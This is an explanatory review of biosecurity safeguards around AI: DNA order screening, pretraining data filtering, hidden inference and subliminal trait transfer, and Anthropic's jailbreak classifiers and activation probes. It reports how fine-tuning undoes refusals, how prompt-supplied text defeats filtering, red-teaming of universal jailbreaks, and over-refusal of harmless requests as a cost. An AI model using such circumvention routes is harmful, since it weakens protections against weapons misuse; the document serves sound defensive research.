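Horvitz and Wittmann wrote their first report for a workshop in October 2023. The biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council, who attended, advised them not to distribute it. They then followed security engineers' practice of fixing a newly discovered software flaw before describing it in public. They consulted Microsoft's security staff and adopted a procedure from computer emergency response teams, which coordinate such repairs.

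They first had to decide whom to tell. Jacob Beal, who works on screening software at the research company RTX BBN, argued that there was little point in excluding people who could already repeat the experiment within hours, and no reason to help anyone else do so. Over two years the group grew to include DNA makers, developers of screening tools and biosecurity specialists. The group had shared the software updates with organizations around the world by the time the paper appeared, according to Microsoft Research's *Ideas* (2025).

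Publishing the variants in full would have let other researchers check the results, but it might also have helped someone find sequences that the tools miss. The team's 2026 follow-up therefore uses managed access. To get the data, researchers can apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva.

The arrangement limits independent checking. Employees of companies that develop or use screening software co-wrote both studies. Their involvement made the repairs possible, but it also means that the companies helped evaluate their own products. Outsiders cannot repeat the tests unless IBBIS approves their request.

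### How well the updates held up

The follow-up tested whether the four updated tools could still recognize the variants from short stretches of DNA. A 2024 US government framework calls for screening tools to recognize sequences of concern in stretches of 200 nucleotides (the letters of DNA), and recommends lowering this to 50 by October 2026. Two tools met the 50-nucleotide standard without further changes. Of the other two, one missed too many hazardous sequences and one raised too many false alarms, though newer versions of both did better.

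The researchers concluded that updated similarity screening is effective against widely used design tools. Their choice of variants somewhat favored this result, because they included only those that at least three of the four screening tools had already detected at full length. The test shows that the screening tools usually still detected these variants from less of the sequence, but it provides little evidence about the variants they had missed at full length.

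Wittmann and colleagues expect similarity screening to become less effective as design tools improve. The screening software measures resemblance, and detection fell as the sequences became less like the originals.

### What screening by function would need

A semantic filter for DNA orders would predict what the encoded protein does. Predicting this for every possible protein is far beyond current methods, but Abel and colleagues point out that screening requires much less. A model only has to test whether each dangerous function on a short list can be confidently ruled out. If a function can't be ruled out, or if the protein probably has it, a person reviews the order.

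They recommend starting with protein toxins, because scientists understand relatively well how the structure of a toxin produces its effect. A model for one kind of toxin would need three sets of data:

- examples that have the function, including computer-generated variants
- a wide range of proteins that do not have it
- a separate test set from other groups of organisms, with little resemblance to the training examples and with some artificial proteins that researchers have tested in a laboratory

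Such data are scarce. Most measurements of protein function come from natural proteins or their close mutants, and from a few well-studied organisms. Data showing which changes leave a toxin working would also be dangerous if misused. Abel and colleagues therefore propose several levels of access. Model developers would work with the data inside secure institutions, trusted DNA makers and toolmakers would receive only the trained models, and everyone else would send sequences to a screening service.

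Using a separate model for each function could also produce too many false alarms. Suppose that a DNA maker runs 50 models, each of which wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless sequences, and that their mistakes are independent. The share of harmless sequences that at least one model flags is then

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{50} \approx 4.9\%$$

A short stretch of DNA may not contain enough information to predict any function. In that case the software would need context, such as the customer's identity and other orders. In July 2026 Wittmann and colleagues wrote that no tool that predicts function or uses such context was ready for routine use. Abel and colleagues note, however, that some existing products include elements of function prediction.

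### Testing on unfamiliar proteins

Researchers often test a classifier by setting aside a random fifth of their examples. With proteins this can be misleading, because many toxins have close relatives. If one relative is in the training set and another is in the test set, a model can get the second right because it resembles the first. Researchers have to keep whole families of similar sequences out of training and test on those to find out whether the model has learned anything beyond resemblance.

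Khan (2025), in *SafeBench-Seq*, tested how well models detect toxins when similar proteins are kept out of the training data. He sorted 854 proteins, half of them toxins, into 597 clusters, so that proteins in different clusters shared at most 40% of their sequence. His models used simple measurements such as the proportion of each amino acid and the protein's electric charge. When he split the proteins randomly into training and test sets, and used a threshold that flagged about 1% of harmless proteins, the best model caught 27% of the toxins. When he kept whole clusters out of training, it caught 12%. To catch 95% of the toxins, it had to flag 51% of the harmless proteins.

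A more capable classifier did better in Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson's *BioFirewall* (2026). It used a protein language model, which learns patterns from protein sequences as a chatbot's model learns them from text. The test set contained 482 safe stand-ins for hazardous proteins and 362 harmless proteins, and the researchers again kept whole clusters out of training. The classifier caught 72% of the stand-ins and flagged four of the harmless proteins (1.1%). The margin of error on the 72% is wide, from 43% to 89%, partly because proteins in the same cluster are so alike that they provide little independent evidence. The screening software that Ali and colleagues released does not include this classifier.

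General-purpose language models, including several versions of Claude, did not reliably screen raw sequences, and whether they answered at all depended heavily on the kind of sequence.

Language models appeared to do much better in Hasan's *CRC-Screen* (2026), but they were reading descriptions instead of sequences. Hasan took 200 toxins and 400 harmless proteins from a public database and left out one family of toxins at a time, ten families in all. He compared three signals:

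- the number of five-amino-acid runs that a protein shares with known toxins, a form of n-gram matching
- the average hazard rating from five language models that read the protein's name, organism, keywords and description
- the similarity in meaning between that written record and the records of known toxins

He then used toxins from other families to set the threshold for an alarm. If n is the number of these toxins, m is the number that the threshold would miss, and α is the highest acceptable miss rate, the threshold has to satisfy

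$$\frac{m+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

With about 55 toxins and α at 5%, the threshold could miss only one. Some toxins shared so little with any other toxin that n-gram matching needed an extremely low threshold to catch them, and at that threshold it flagged every harmless protein. The three signals together missed none of the 138 toxins in the ten tests and raised one false alarm in 276 checks of harmless proteins.

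| Method | Toxins caught | Harmless proteins flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Khan, simple measurements | 12% | 1% |
| Khan, same model with a lower threshold | 95% | 51% |
| Ali and colleagues, protein language model | 72% | 1.1% |
| Hasan, n-gram matching alone | 100% | 100% |
| Hasan, all three signals | 100% | 0.4% |

The last row is weaker evidence than it looks. The language models read keyword lists from a database, but a DNA order contains a sequence, and the customer may supply no description or a false one. Hasan used a keyword from the same database to decide which proteins counted as toxins, so the lists may have revealed some of the answers. The models' instructions also named a few toxins as examples. The n-gram result exaggerates the weakness of similarity screening because Hasan deliberately used a much cruder comparison than commercial tools do.

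By Hasan's formula, a developer would need at least 999 toxins for setting the threshold to guarantee a miss rate of 0.1%, even if the screen missed none of them. The guarantee holds only if future toxins are like those examples. For unfamiliar families, Hasan could guarantee only a ceiling on the expected miss rate of 24% to 49%, depending on the family.

### What false alarms cost

A DNA maker that screened 100,000 harmless sequences would have to review about 1,100 at the false-positive rate of Ali and colleagues' classifier, or 51,000 at the rate Khan needed to catch 95% of toxins. Each review takes an expert's time and delays a customer. *ADAPT* (2026) describes this follow-up as expensive and an obstacle to wider screening.

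Almost all of these alarms would be false. James Diggans of the DNA maker Twist Bioscience told reporters in 2025 that "close to zero" people had tried to produce malicious proteins. If one sequence in a million were harmful, a false-positive rate of 1.1% would produce about 11,000 false alarms for each harmful sequence.

Similarity screening also raises false alarms, because its lists depend heavily on which organism a gene comes from, and even in very dangerous bacteria most genes have little or nothing to do with causing disease. Predicting what a gene does could reduce these false alarms and also catch hazards with unfamiliar sequences.

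### Standards and legal duties

Developers can only compare their tools fairly if they agree on what the tools should flag. The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, which brings together DNA makers, toolmakers, policymakers and scientists, has produced a shared definition and a collection of 1.1 million test sequences. Alexanian, Beal and colleagues (2026), in *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern*, describe how they ran four tools on the collection and combined the results:

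| Results from the four tools | Initial category |
|---|---|
| At least one flags the sequence and none clears it | Flag |
| At least two clear it and none flags it | No flag |
| At least one flags it and at least one clears it | Disputed |
| None flags it and at most one clears it | Optional |

The tools agreed on whether to flag 80.5% of the sequences, and 4.4% were disputed. They agreed on only 52.8% of the sequences from the regulated organisms and toxins themselves, mainly because scientists know too little about many of the genes to judge them. The consortium then wrote rules for particular groups of sequences, including one that clears the genes for ribosomal RNA, which every cell uses to make proteins. The rules reduced the number of disputed sequences by 44.3% for regulated viruses and by 10.7% overall.

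Alexanian and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between tools does not prove that they are right. The collection consists mainly of sequences from public databases, so a tool could do well on it and still miss AI-designed variants. The consortium is developing separate tests for those variants, along with criteria based on function. Only approved organizations can access the collection, as with the data from the Paraphrase Project's follow-up.

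Screening began as an industry norm, and governments have been slow to make it a legal duty. The UK issued guidance in 2024, and in 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that covers screening. By April 2026 the UK, the US, New Zealand and the EU had all put forward guidance or legislation, according to *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* (2026), but these efforts still focused on lists of dangerous organisms. In June 2026 Alexanian and colleagues described the American, British and European regulations as still in development.

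One reason for the delay is that requiring screening may put a country's own DNA makers at a disadvantage. SecureDNA, a free system, could reduce this problem. It compares orders with a list of hazards without revealing the customer's sequence to the operators or the list to the customer. It looks for exact matches of short runs, but its developers also add predicted working variants to the list, so it can catch some sequences that nobody has yet found in nature. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2026), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, argue that countries in the Biological Weapons Convention may already be obliged to require such screening if it costs nothing. They expect screening to keep pandemic agents out of most people's reach for many years, but to weaken gradually as protein design advances.

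## Removing hazardous documents from training data

AI developers can remove texts on dangerous subjects before a language model learns from them. This is much earlier than a DNA maker can act, since it can only check a sequence that someone has already decided to order. A model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token in a large collection of web pages and papers. Later training mostly shapes how it uses that knowledge, for example by teaching it to refuse some requests.

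Filtering the training text is especially attractive for models whose weights anyone can download. A company that runs its own model can also filter the model's answers, but a person with a downloaded copy can switch such filters off. They can also undo the model's refusals by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) write in *Deep Ignorance* that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, had been enough to undo existing safeguards. They expected knowledge that a model had never acquired to be harder to add later, and trained several models from scratch to test this.

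### A blocklist followed by a classifier

The researchers used 24,453 biology papers instead of real weapons instructions. Experts had chosen the papers as a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge relevant to biological weapons. A language model read 15,231 of them and picked out technical terms that rarely occur in ordinary text, then checked each term's relevance. The researchers dropped terms that were also common in general biology papers, which left a blocklist of 6,178 terms.

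The full filter has two stages:

1. Software counts the blocklist terms in each document. A document with fewer than two stays in the training text.
2. A small classifier reads every document with two or more terms, in chunks if it is long. If any chunk scores above a threshold, the software removes the document.

About 91% of documents passed the first stage and never reached the classifier. This kept the computing needed to build and run the filter down to 0.83% of that used to train the model. The classifier's threshold for removal was very cautious, at 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. Raising it to 0.5 would have reduced the share of documents removed from the last phase of training from 4.96% to 2.02%.

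The first stage can also work alone, as a string-level filter that removes every document with two listed terms. In a test on labeled documents, it had 98% recall but only 44% precision.

### What the second stage added

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights in two phases, a main phase of 500 billion tokens of web text and a final phase of 50 billion tokens with more scientific papers and encyclopedia articles. The blocklist alone removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase. The table shows what the blocklist and the classifier removed in the final phase, and how the finished models performed.

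| Filter | Removed in final phase | Hazard questions, options shown | Hazard questions, options hidden | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist alone | 9.36% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist alone, with the classifier added in the final phase | 4.96% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier throughout | 4.96% | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

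The hazard questions come from a public multiple-choice test with four options, so guessing scores 25%. However, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, and three other language models all answered 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly from the options alone. The researchers removed those 405 questions from the version of the test that shows the options. In the other version, they measured the probability the model gave each answer separately, so it could not compare the options.

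All three filtered models scored about as well as guessing when the options were hidden, and roughly ten points above chance when they were shown. The higher scores may reflect shortcuts for spotting the right answer that remained after the cleanup.

The string-level filter therefore removed about as much hazardous knowledge as the version with a semantic second stage. It could do this because false alarms do little harm here. A wrongly deleted web page needs no expert review, unlike a flagged DNA order. It is one of about 410 million, and the researchers replaced it with another. The classifier's main benefit was saving harmless text. It does not seem to have made the models much more capable, since nearly all of their apparent gain in general ability comes from one test, in which a model predicts the last word of a passage.

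Even with the classifier, the filter removed many irrelevant documents. A random sample of the removed documents included a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament that Covid had cut short, a news report on oil prices, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure the error rates on the actual training text, but they think the false-positive rate was probably high.

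### Whether the knowledge stays out

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the collection of hazardous papers. The filtered models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, over ten times longer than models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. This held whether the training data was filtered with the blocklist alone or with the classifier as well. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' hazard scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of hazardous text.

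O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many. Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and someone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands. They think good data would be harder to obtain than computing power, since the hazardous papers and related test questions cost more than $200,000 to assemble.

Where the data are easy to get, filtering offers much less protection. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences. The filtered models did worse on viral proteins and about as well as before on others, and the difference grew with the size of the model. But fine-tuning on the missing virus families restored the lost performance, at a cost of about $80 in computing time even for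 the largest model. This is an awkward result for developers who have pointed to filtering as a reason why they can safely release a model's weights, as some have according to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). (AISI is the UK government's AI Security Institute, which also took part in the Deep Ignorance research.)

An attacker can also skip the fine-tuning and supply the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of hazardous papers. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models answered well, as did the unfiltered model. A filtered model connected to a search engine could retrieve the same material. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using such passages, but no combination of defenses withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

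A person who can already find the right hazardous passage may gain little from a model that repeats it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies that run their own models could benefit by keeping the removed material in a separate database and opening it only to trusted users, such as vaccine researchers.

Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behavior. In other experiments, removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to trick into giving harmful answers, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference arises because a model can be abusive without specialized knowledge, whereas precise scientific facts come from few documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise describes filtering as more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviors.

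### Whose writing a word list removes

Deleting a page does little harm to the model, but the deletions can mostly affect particular groups of people. The best-known example is C4, a collection of web text that Google researchers released in 2019 and used to train the T5 language models. To keep out pornography and abuse, they removed every page that contained any word from a public list of obscene and offensive terms.

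In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues used software to estimate the dialect of each document. They found that the list had removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in English associated with Hispanic writers, compared with 6% of those in English associated with white writers. The list was also unusually likely to remove pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people, although many of these pages were neither sexual nor offensive. When the researchers grouped a sample of the removed pages by subject, the mostly sexual groups made up only 31% of the sample. Other groups dealt with subjects such as medicine and law.

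The C4 rule was much cruder than the one in Deep Ignorance, which required two technical terms. Benchmarks of general ability would hardly reveal this kind of loss, because a model can do well on a science exam even if its developers removed much of what a community wrote about itself. Using a classifier may not solve the problem. Sap, Card and colleagues found in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019) that classifiers trained on common datasets were more likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive.

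### Classifiers and smaller units

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared string matching with trained classifiers for finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in Anthropic's pretraining data. The method that used the least compute measured the density of listed names in each document. They also fine-tuned a small language model as a classifier and prompted a much larger one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

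On artificial test documents, Sonnet did slightly better than the small classifier, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.96 against 0.94. But when the researchers filtered real training text, the small classifier alone worked best. Adding the list of names did not consistently improve the results, perhaps because the classifier already caught most of the same documents. Adding Sonnet as a second step slightly raised the finished model's score on hazardous questions instead of lowering it. The artificial documents were probably too different from the real ones for the first test to reliably predict these results.

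The best filter lowered the hazard score from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction because they count only the part of the score above the 25% that guessing would achieve:

$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} \approx 0.33$$

Two thirds of the measured knowledge therefore remained. The filter caused no significant loss in any of the harmless abilities they tested.

A document can also be too large a unit to filter, since a long and otherwise useful text may contain one hazardous paragraph. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered single tokens instead, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Their classifier used the words on both sides of each token, because a word like "virus" can refer to an infection or a computer program. The most effective version replaced each medical token with a blank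 marker.

The largest model tested, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text after token filtering only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one 7,000th of the computing. Removing whole documents was far less effective, matching an unfiltered model trained with about one 30th of the computing. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions and did slightly worse in biology, but showed no measurable loss in other subjects. It was also easier to train to refuse medical questions than the unfiltered model, apparently because it only had to separate familiar material from unfamiliar.

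Finding enough correctly labeled text is still difficult. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) discusses an alternative that depends less on perfect labels. During training, developers direct the text they identify as hazardous into a reserved group of weights, which they can later delete. Hazardous text that they missed tends to end up in the same weights, and some experiments of this kind still worked when the labels covered only half the hazardous examples.

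### What developers disclose

Many developers now filter their pretraining data but publish few details. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it had filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the training data of its open-weight model, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). O'Brien and colleagues looked at several such statements that year and found none that explained precisely what the company had removed, how much, or how it had tested the result. Their co-author Stella Biderman told Fortune that the companies withhold details for competitive reasons and because of copyright risks.

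The more recent *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) is also brief. It describes removing duplicates and near-duplicates to limit memorization, and removing sexual content and sensitive personal data. The developers plan to add detection tailored to individual harms. An outsider could not use such a description to estimate a filter's recall or find out whose writing the filter removed.

### Working out what was removed

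Even a filter that caught every explicit statement about a subject would leave traces of it in other texts, and small traces can be enough for a model to learn something. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, learned basic French from short French phrases in some of those documents. They also note that a text can improve a model's ability in a subject without containing any knowledge of it. A classifier that looks for the knowledge will miss such texts.

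In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can infer a fact that no document states. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on distances between well-known cities and a place called only "City 50337". One example gave its distance from Sydney as 16,900 km. Afterward, the model could identify City 50337 as Paris, say that it was in France, and name foods people commonly ate there.

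The unnamed city can be located from its distances to known cities. Its distance from Sydney places it on a circle around Sydney. Its distance from a second city gives another circle, which crosses the first at no more than two points, and a third distance normally determines which point is correct. No single example identifies the city as Paris, and a blocklist containing "Paris" would not remove any of the examples.

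The researchers made the task harder by adding errors to the distances and leaving out known cities less than 2,000 km from the hidden city. They trained ten versions of GPT-3.5, each on about 25,000 examples covering five hidden cities. The models predicted distances to faraway cities with an average error of 283 km but did worse on nearby ones. They consistently answered questions about the country, the city and its food correctly more often than chance would predict.

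There were five tasks in all:

| What the training examples contained | What the model had to work out |
|---|---|
| Distances from unnamed cities | Which cities they were |
| Results of single coin flips | Whether each coin was biased |
| Inputs and outputs of unnamed functions | What each function computed |
| Outputs from a mixture of two functions, with no name for either | Both functions |
| Results of calculations with hidden values of 0 or 1 | Each hidden value |

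The models beat their baselines on all five tasks, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the four that both attempted. The ability was still unreliable. For instance, GPT-3.5 never learned some of the functions, and smaller models had particular trouble with complex structures.

For comparison, the researchers put up to 200 of the examples in GPT-3.5's prompt instead of training on them, and did not let it reason step by step. The model essentially failed to identify the cities, the coin biases and the hidden values. The fine-tuned models therefore probably made the inference during training, which produces no written reasoning to monitor.

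These conditions favored inference much more than a filtered training set would. The models were trained on thousands of examples about each hidden fact, nearly all in the same form, whereas a filtered set would contain only a few scattered traces of a removed subject. GPT-3.5 had already learned a great deal about Paris, so it only had to connect a new label to the city. A model trained without a subject would have to construct the missing fact. The function task comes closer to this, but its functions were simple, such as dividing by three and rounding down.

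Later experiments have also had mixed results. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots, one of which always answered in German. They then showed it sample answers without saying which chatbot had written them. GPT-4o could name the German-speaking chatbot but mostly failed to name the other two, one of which gave wrong yes-or-no answers while the other used words beginning with vowels. The smaller GPT-4o mini struggled with all three.

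Models also make false connections in the same way. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu et al., 2025) found, in tests on five models, that fine-tuning on new facts led to correct inferences when two concepts were causally linked and to invented ones when they were not. Someone who asked a filtered model for a missing fact might therefore get a confident wrong answer and have no easy way to tell that it was wrong.

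Training on a narrow set of harmless facts can also change a model's general behavior. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers trained a model to give 19th-century names for birds. The model then acted as if it were living in the 19th century when asked about other subjects. The bird names contained nothing harmful for a filter to remove.

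None of these studies shows a model reconstructing weapons knowledge that a filter had removed. The Deep Ignorance results are some evidence that models can't do this, at least small ones. The training text still contained plenty of general biology, yet the filtered models did no better than chance on the hazard questions when the options were hidden. Larger models may be different, since GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at this kind of inference. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, but their largest model was far smaller than today's leading systems.

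### Preferences passed on through numbers

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have written. Cloud, Le and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that such text can pass on a trait without mentioning it:

1. The researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
2. Software discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
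3. A second model, the student, trains on the remaining lists. It starts from the same weights as the teacher but never receives the instruction about cats.
4. The researchers ask the student for its favorite animal, and it often names the cat.

The effect did not appear when the teacher and student were different models. Cloud and colleagues explained this mathematically. If the two start from the same weights, under certain conditions, training the student to imitate any of the teacher's outputs also moves the student's weights toward the teacher's. A student trained to imitate the teacher's numbers can therefore also acquire its animal preferences.

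Researchers still disagree about when this happens. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. In their tests, the effect was strongest with medium-sized additions and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instruction at the start of the conversation. One student model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers when given the same instruction as in training, and in 12.9% when the researchers left the instruction out.

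Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute this explanation. When they adjusted the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights, separately for each size of addition, the effect grew steadily stronger as the addition got smaller. After training on 25,800 lists, a student with the smallest addition named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trained. Larger additions also passed on the preference when the researchers penalized big changes to the weights, and so did training all the weights on far more lists. The effect thus seems to depend on how tightly training limits changes to the student, and it was strengthened by the kind of limits that developers often use to prevent unexpected side effects.

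Later work also suggests that the effect does not strictly require shared starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran thousands of tests with small models and counted how often a student's preference for the animal exceeded that of every control student. This happened in 97% of runs when the teacher and student started from the same model, with a typical increase of 35 percentage points. When their starting weights and the order of their pretraining data both differed, it happened in 19% of runs, with a typical increase below one percentage point. Choosing a teacher with different starting weights should therefore make the effect much weaker, but might not eliminate it.

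Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that occurred at the same frequencies, which destroyed any pattern in their order. The new lists still transmitted 40% to 92% of the preference in one family of small models, but only 5% to 36% in another. When the frequencies transmit the preference, a string-level filter has no forbidden sequence to find. A semantic filter that checks one list at a time would also find only ordinary numbers, because the slight excess of some numbers would show up only across thousands of lists.

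Most of these experiments transmitted preferences, such as a favorite animal, rather than technical knowledge. In a variant with ordinary prose, a teacher model that is fond of, say, the United Kingdom answers everyday questions, and fixed rules and a language model remove any answer that seems to hint at the preference. The preference can still pass to the student, even when the two models come from different families. The filter may not have been good enough in this case. Feng and colleagues report that later checks of the remaining answers revealed subtle signs of the preference that people and language models could often spot.

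## Classifiers that read an answer together with its question

A company that runs its own model can check requests and answers during the conversation, whatever the model learned in training. Teaching a model to refuse is not enough, because people keep finding jailbreaks. The most serious are universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field, because a beginner who wanted to build a weapon would need detailed and correct answers to many questions.

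*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a defense against universal jailbreaks in which Anthropic trained semantic filters to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### From a written policy to a classifier

The policy, which Anthropic calls a constitution, lists permitted and restricted kinds of content in plain language. For example, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted and acquiring restricted chemicals is not. The researchers turned these lists into classifiers in three steps:

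1. A language model without refusal training writes requests for every category on the lists, along with harmless and harmful answers.
2. Other models translate and reword these examples and combine them with known jailbreak techniques, so that the same content appears in many forms.
3. The researchers fine-tune two language models on the results and on a pool of ordinary harmless text. One becomes an input classifier, which reads the user's request, and the other an output classifier, which reads the answer.

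The output classifier gives a new score after every token, so the software can stop an answer partway through. The list of permitted content matters as much as the restricted list, because without it the classifiers block too many harmless requests. The company covers a new danger by adding a category and generating new examples.

Anthropic then invited 405 people to attack the system, a practice known as red-teaming, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One apparent success came from a software bug that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

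The version that withstood these attacks during 3,000 hours of human testing refused far too many harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained a lighter version, which increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. In automated tests, the model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts with the lighter version and 14% without classifiers.

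### Judging the whole exchange

In later tests, Anthropic found that the output classifier could classify an answer as harmless even when the conversation gave it a harmful meaning, like the "yes, in March" in the earlier example of Alice's divorce.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It first reads the request alone. As the model writes its answer, the classifier reads each new batch of tokens together with the whole conversation so far. The existing input classifier also worked well on complete exchanges, so the researchers did not need a new training method.

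They red-teamed the old design and the exchange classifier, this time with eight questions. They counted a serious failure when a single attack method produced answers to more than five of the eight, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The old design had 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries, and the exchange classifier had two in 226,000. Four of the 13 attacks worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to develop, by the attackers' own estimates. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours.

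The comparison has two weaknesses. The old classifiers guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the exchange classifier guarded Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, since earlier results suggested that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. The exchange classifier was also a larger model than the old output classifier, which made the new system about 50% more expensive to run. Some of the improvement may come from the larger model's greater capability rather than from its access to the question.

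### A cheap first stage

To reduce computation, the researchers put a smaller exchange classifier in front of the main one. When the small classifier flags an exchange, the larger one decides whether to refuse. The first stage can be very cautious because a false alarm there only uses some extra computation. O'Brien and colleagues had used the same approach on training documents.

The small classifier costs about a third as much to run as the large one and passes on about 10% of traffic. If running the large classifier on everything costs 1, the two stages together cost

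$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.10 \times 1 \approx 0.43$$

The first stage accounts for 77% of this because it has to read everything. Any large saving therefore has to come from a more efficient first stage.

OpenAI also uses two stages. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the company's 2025 description of GPT-5's safeguards includes a fast first classifier that determines only whether content is related to biology. Anthropic's first stage checks for jailbreak attempts instead.

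### Reading the model's internal activity

The cheapest first stage does not read the text at all. To produce each token, a language model computes long lists of numbers called activations, which represent what it has processed so far. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

$$p_t = \sigma(w \cdot a_t + b)$$

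Here $a_t$ contains the activations at token $t$, $w$ and $b$ are numbers learned in training, and $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The model has already computed the activations to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion weights would need about eight billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many.

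Training the probe is harder than this formula suggests, because each training example has one label for the whole exchange. Suppose that two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them becomes harmful later. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared paragraph toward 50%, although nothing in it is harmful. The researchers therefore average the raw scores over 16 tokens, so that a single odd token cannot raise an alarm, and give each position a weight that grows with its averaged score $z_t$:

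$$\text{weight}_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

If the score is −3 in the opening paragraph and 2 in the harmful part, a token in the harmful part counts about 148 ($e^5$) times as much as one in the opening. The probe can then treat the opening as harmless with little penalty. In a completely harmless exchange, the same rule concentrates the penalty on any confident false alarm.

On about 7,000 recorded red-teaming exchanges, the probe did almost as well as the larger classifier, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. The researchers chose the best mixture for each pair on the same exchanges they used to measure it, which slightly favors the combinations, but a simple average did nearly as well.

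In the final system, the probe watches every answer as the model writes it and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. For these exchanges, the decision depends on both scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Since the probe adds almost no compute, the total on the earlier scale is about 0.055, an eighth of the compute used with two classifiers. The probe depends on the activations of one model, here Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the company has to train a new probe for each model it wants to guard.

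### How much the counts establish

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts. No attack worked on all eight questions. The table compares the four designs. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, calculated assuming that failures are rare and independent.

| Design | Serious failures | Queries | Failures per million | 95% range | Relative cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
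|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10–32 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1–32 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small, then large exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 3–21 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1–28 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The range for the exchange classifier includes the entire range for the old design. A direct comparison is also inconclusive. The exchange classifier received 24.5% of the queries in the two tests, so if both designs were equally weak, each of the 15 failures would have had a 24.5% chance of occurring there. The chance of two or fewer is then

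$$\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{15}{k}(0.245)^k(0.755)^{15-k} \approx 0.25$$

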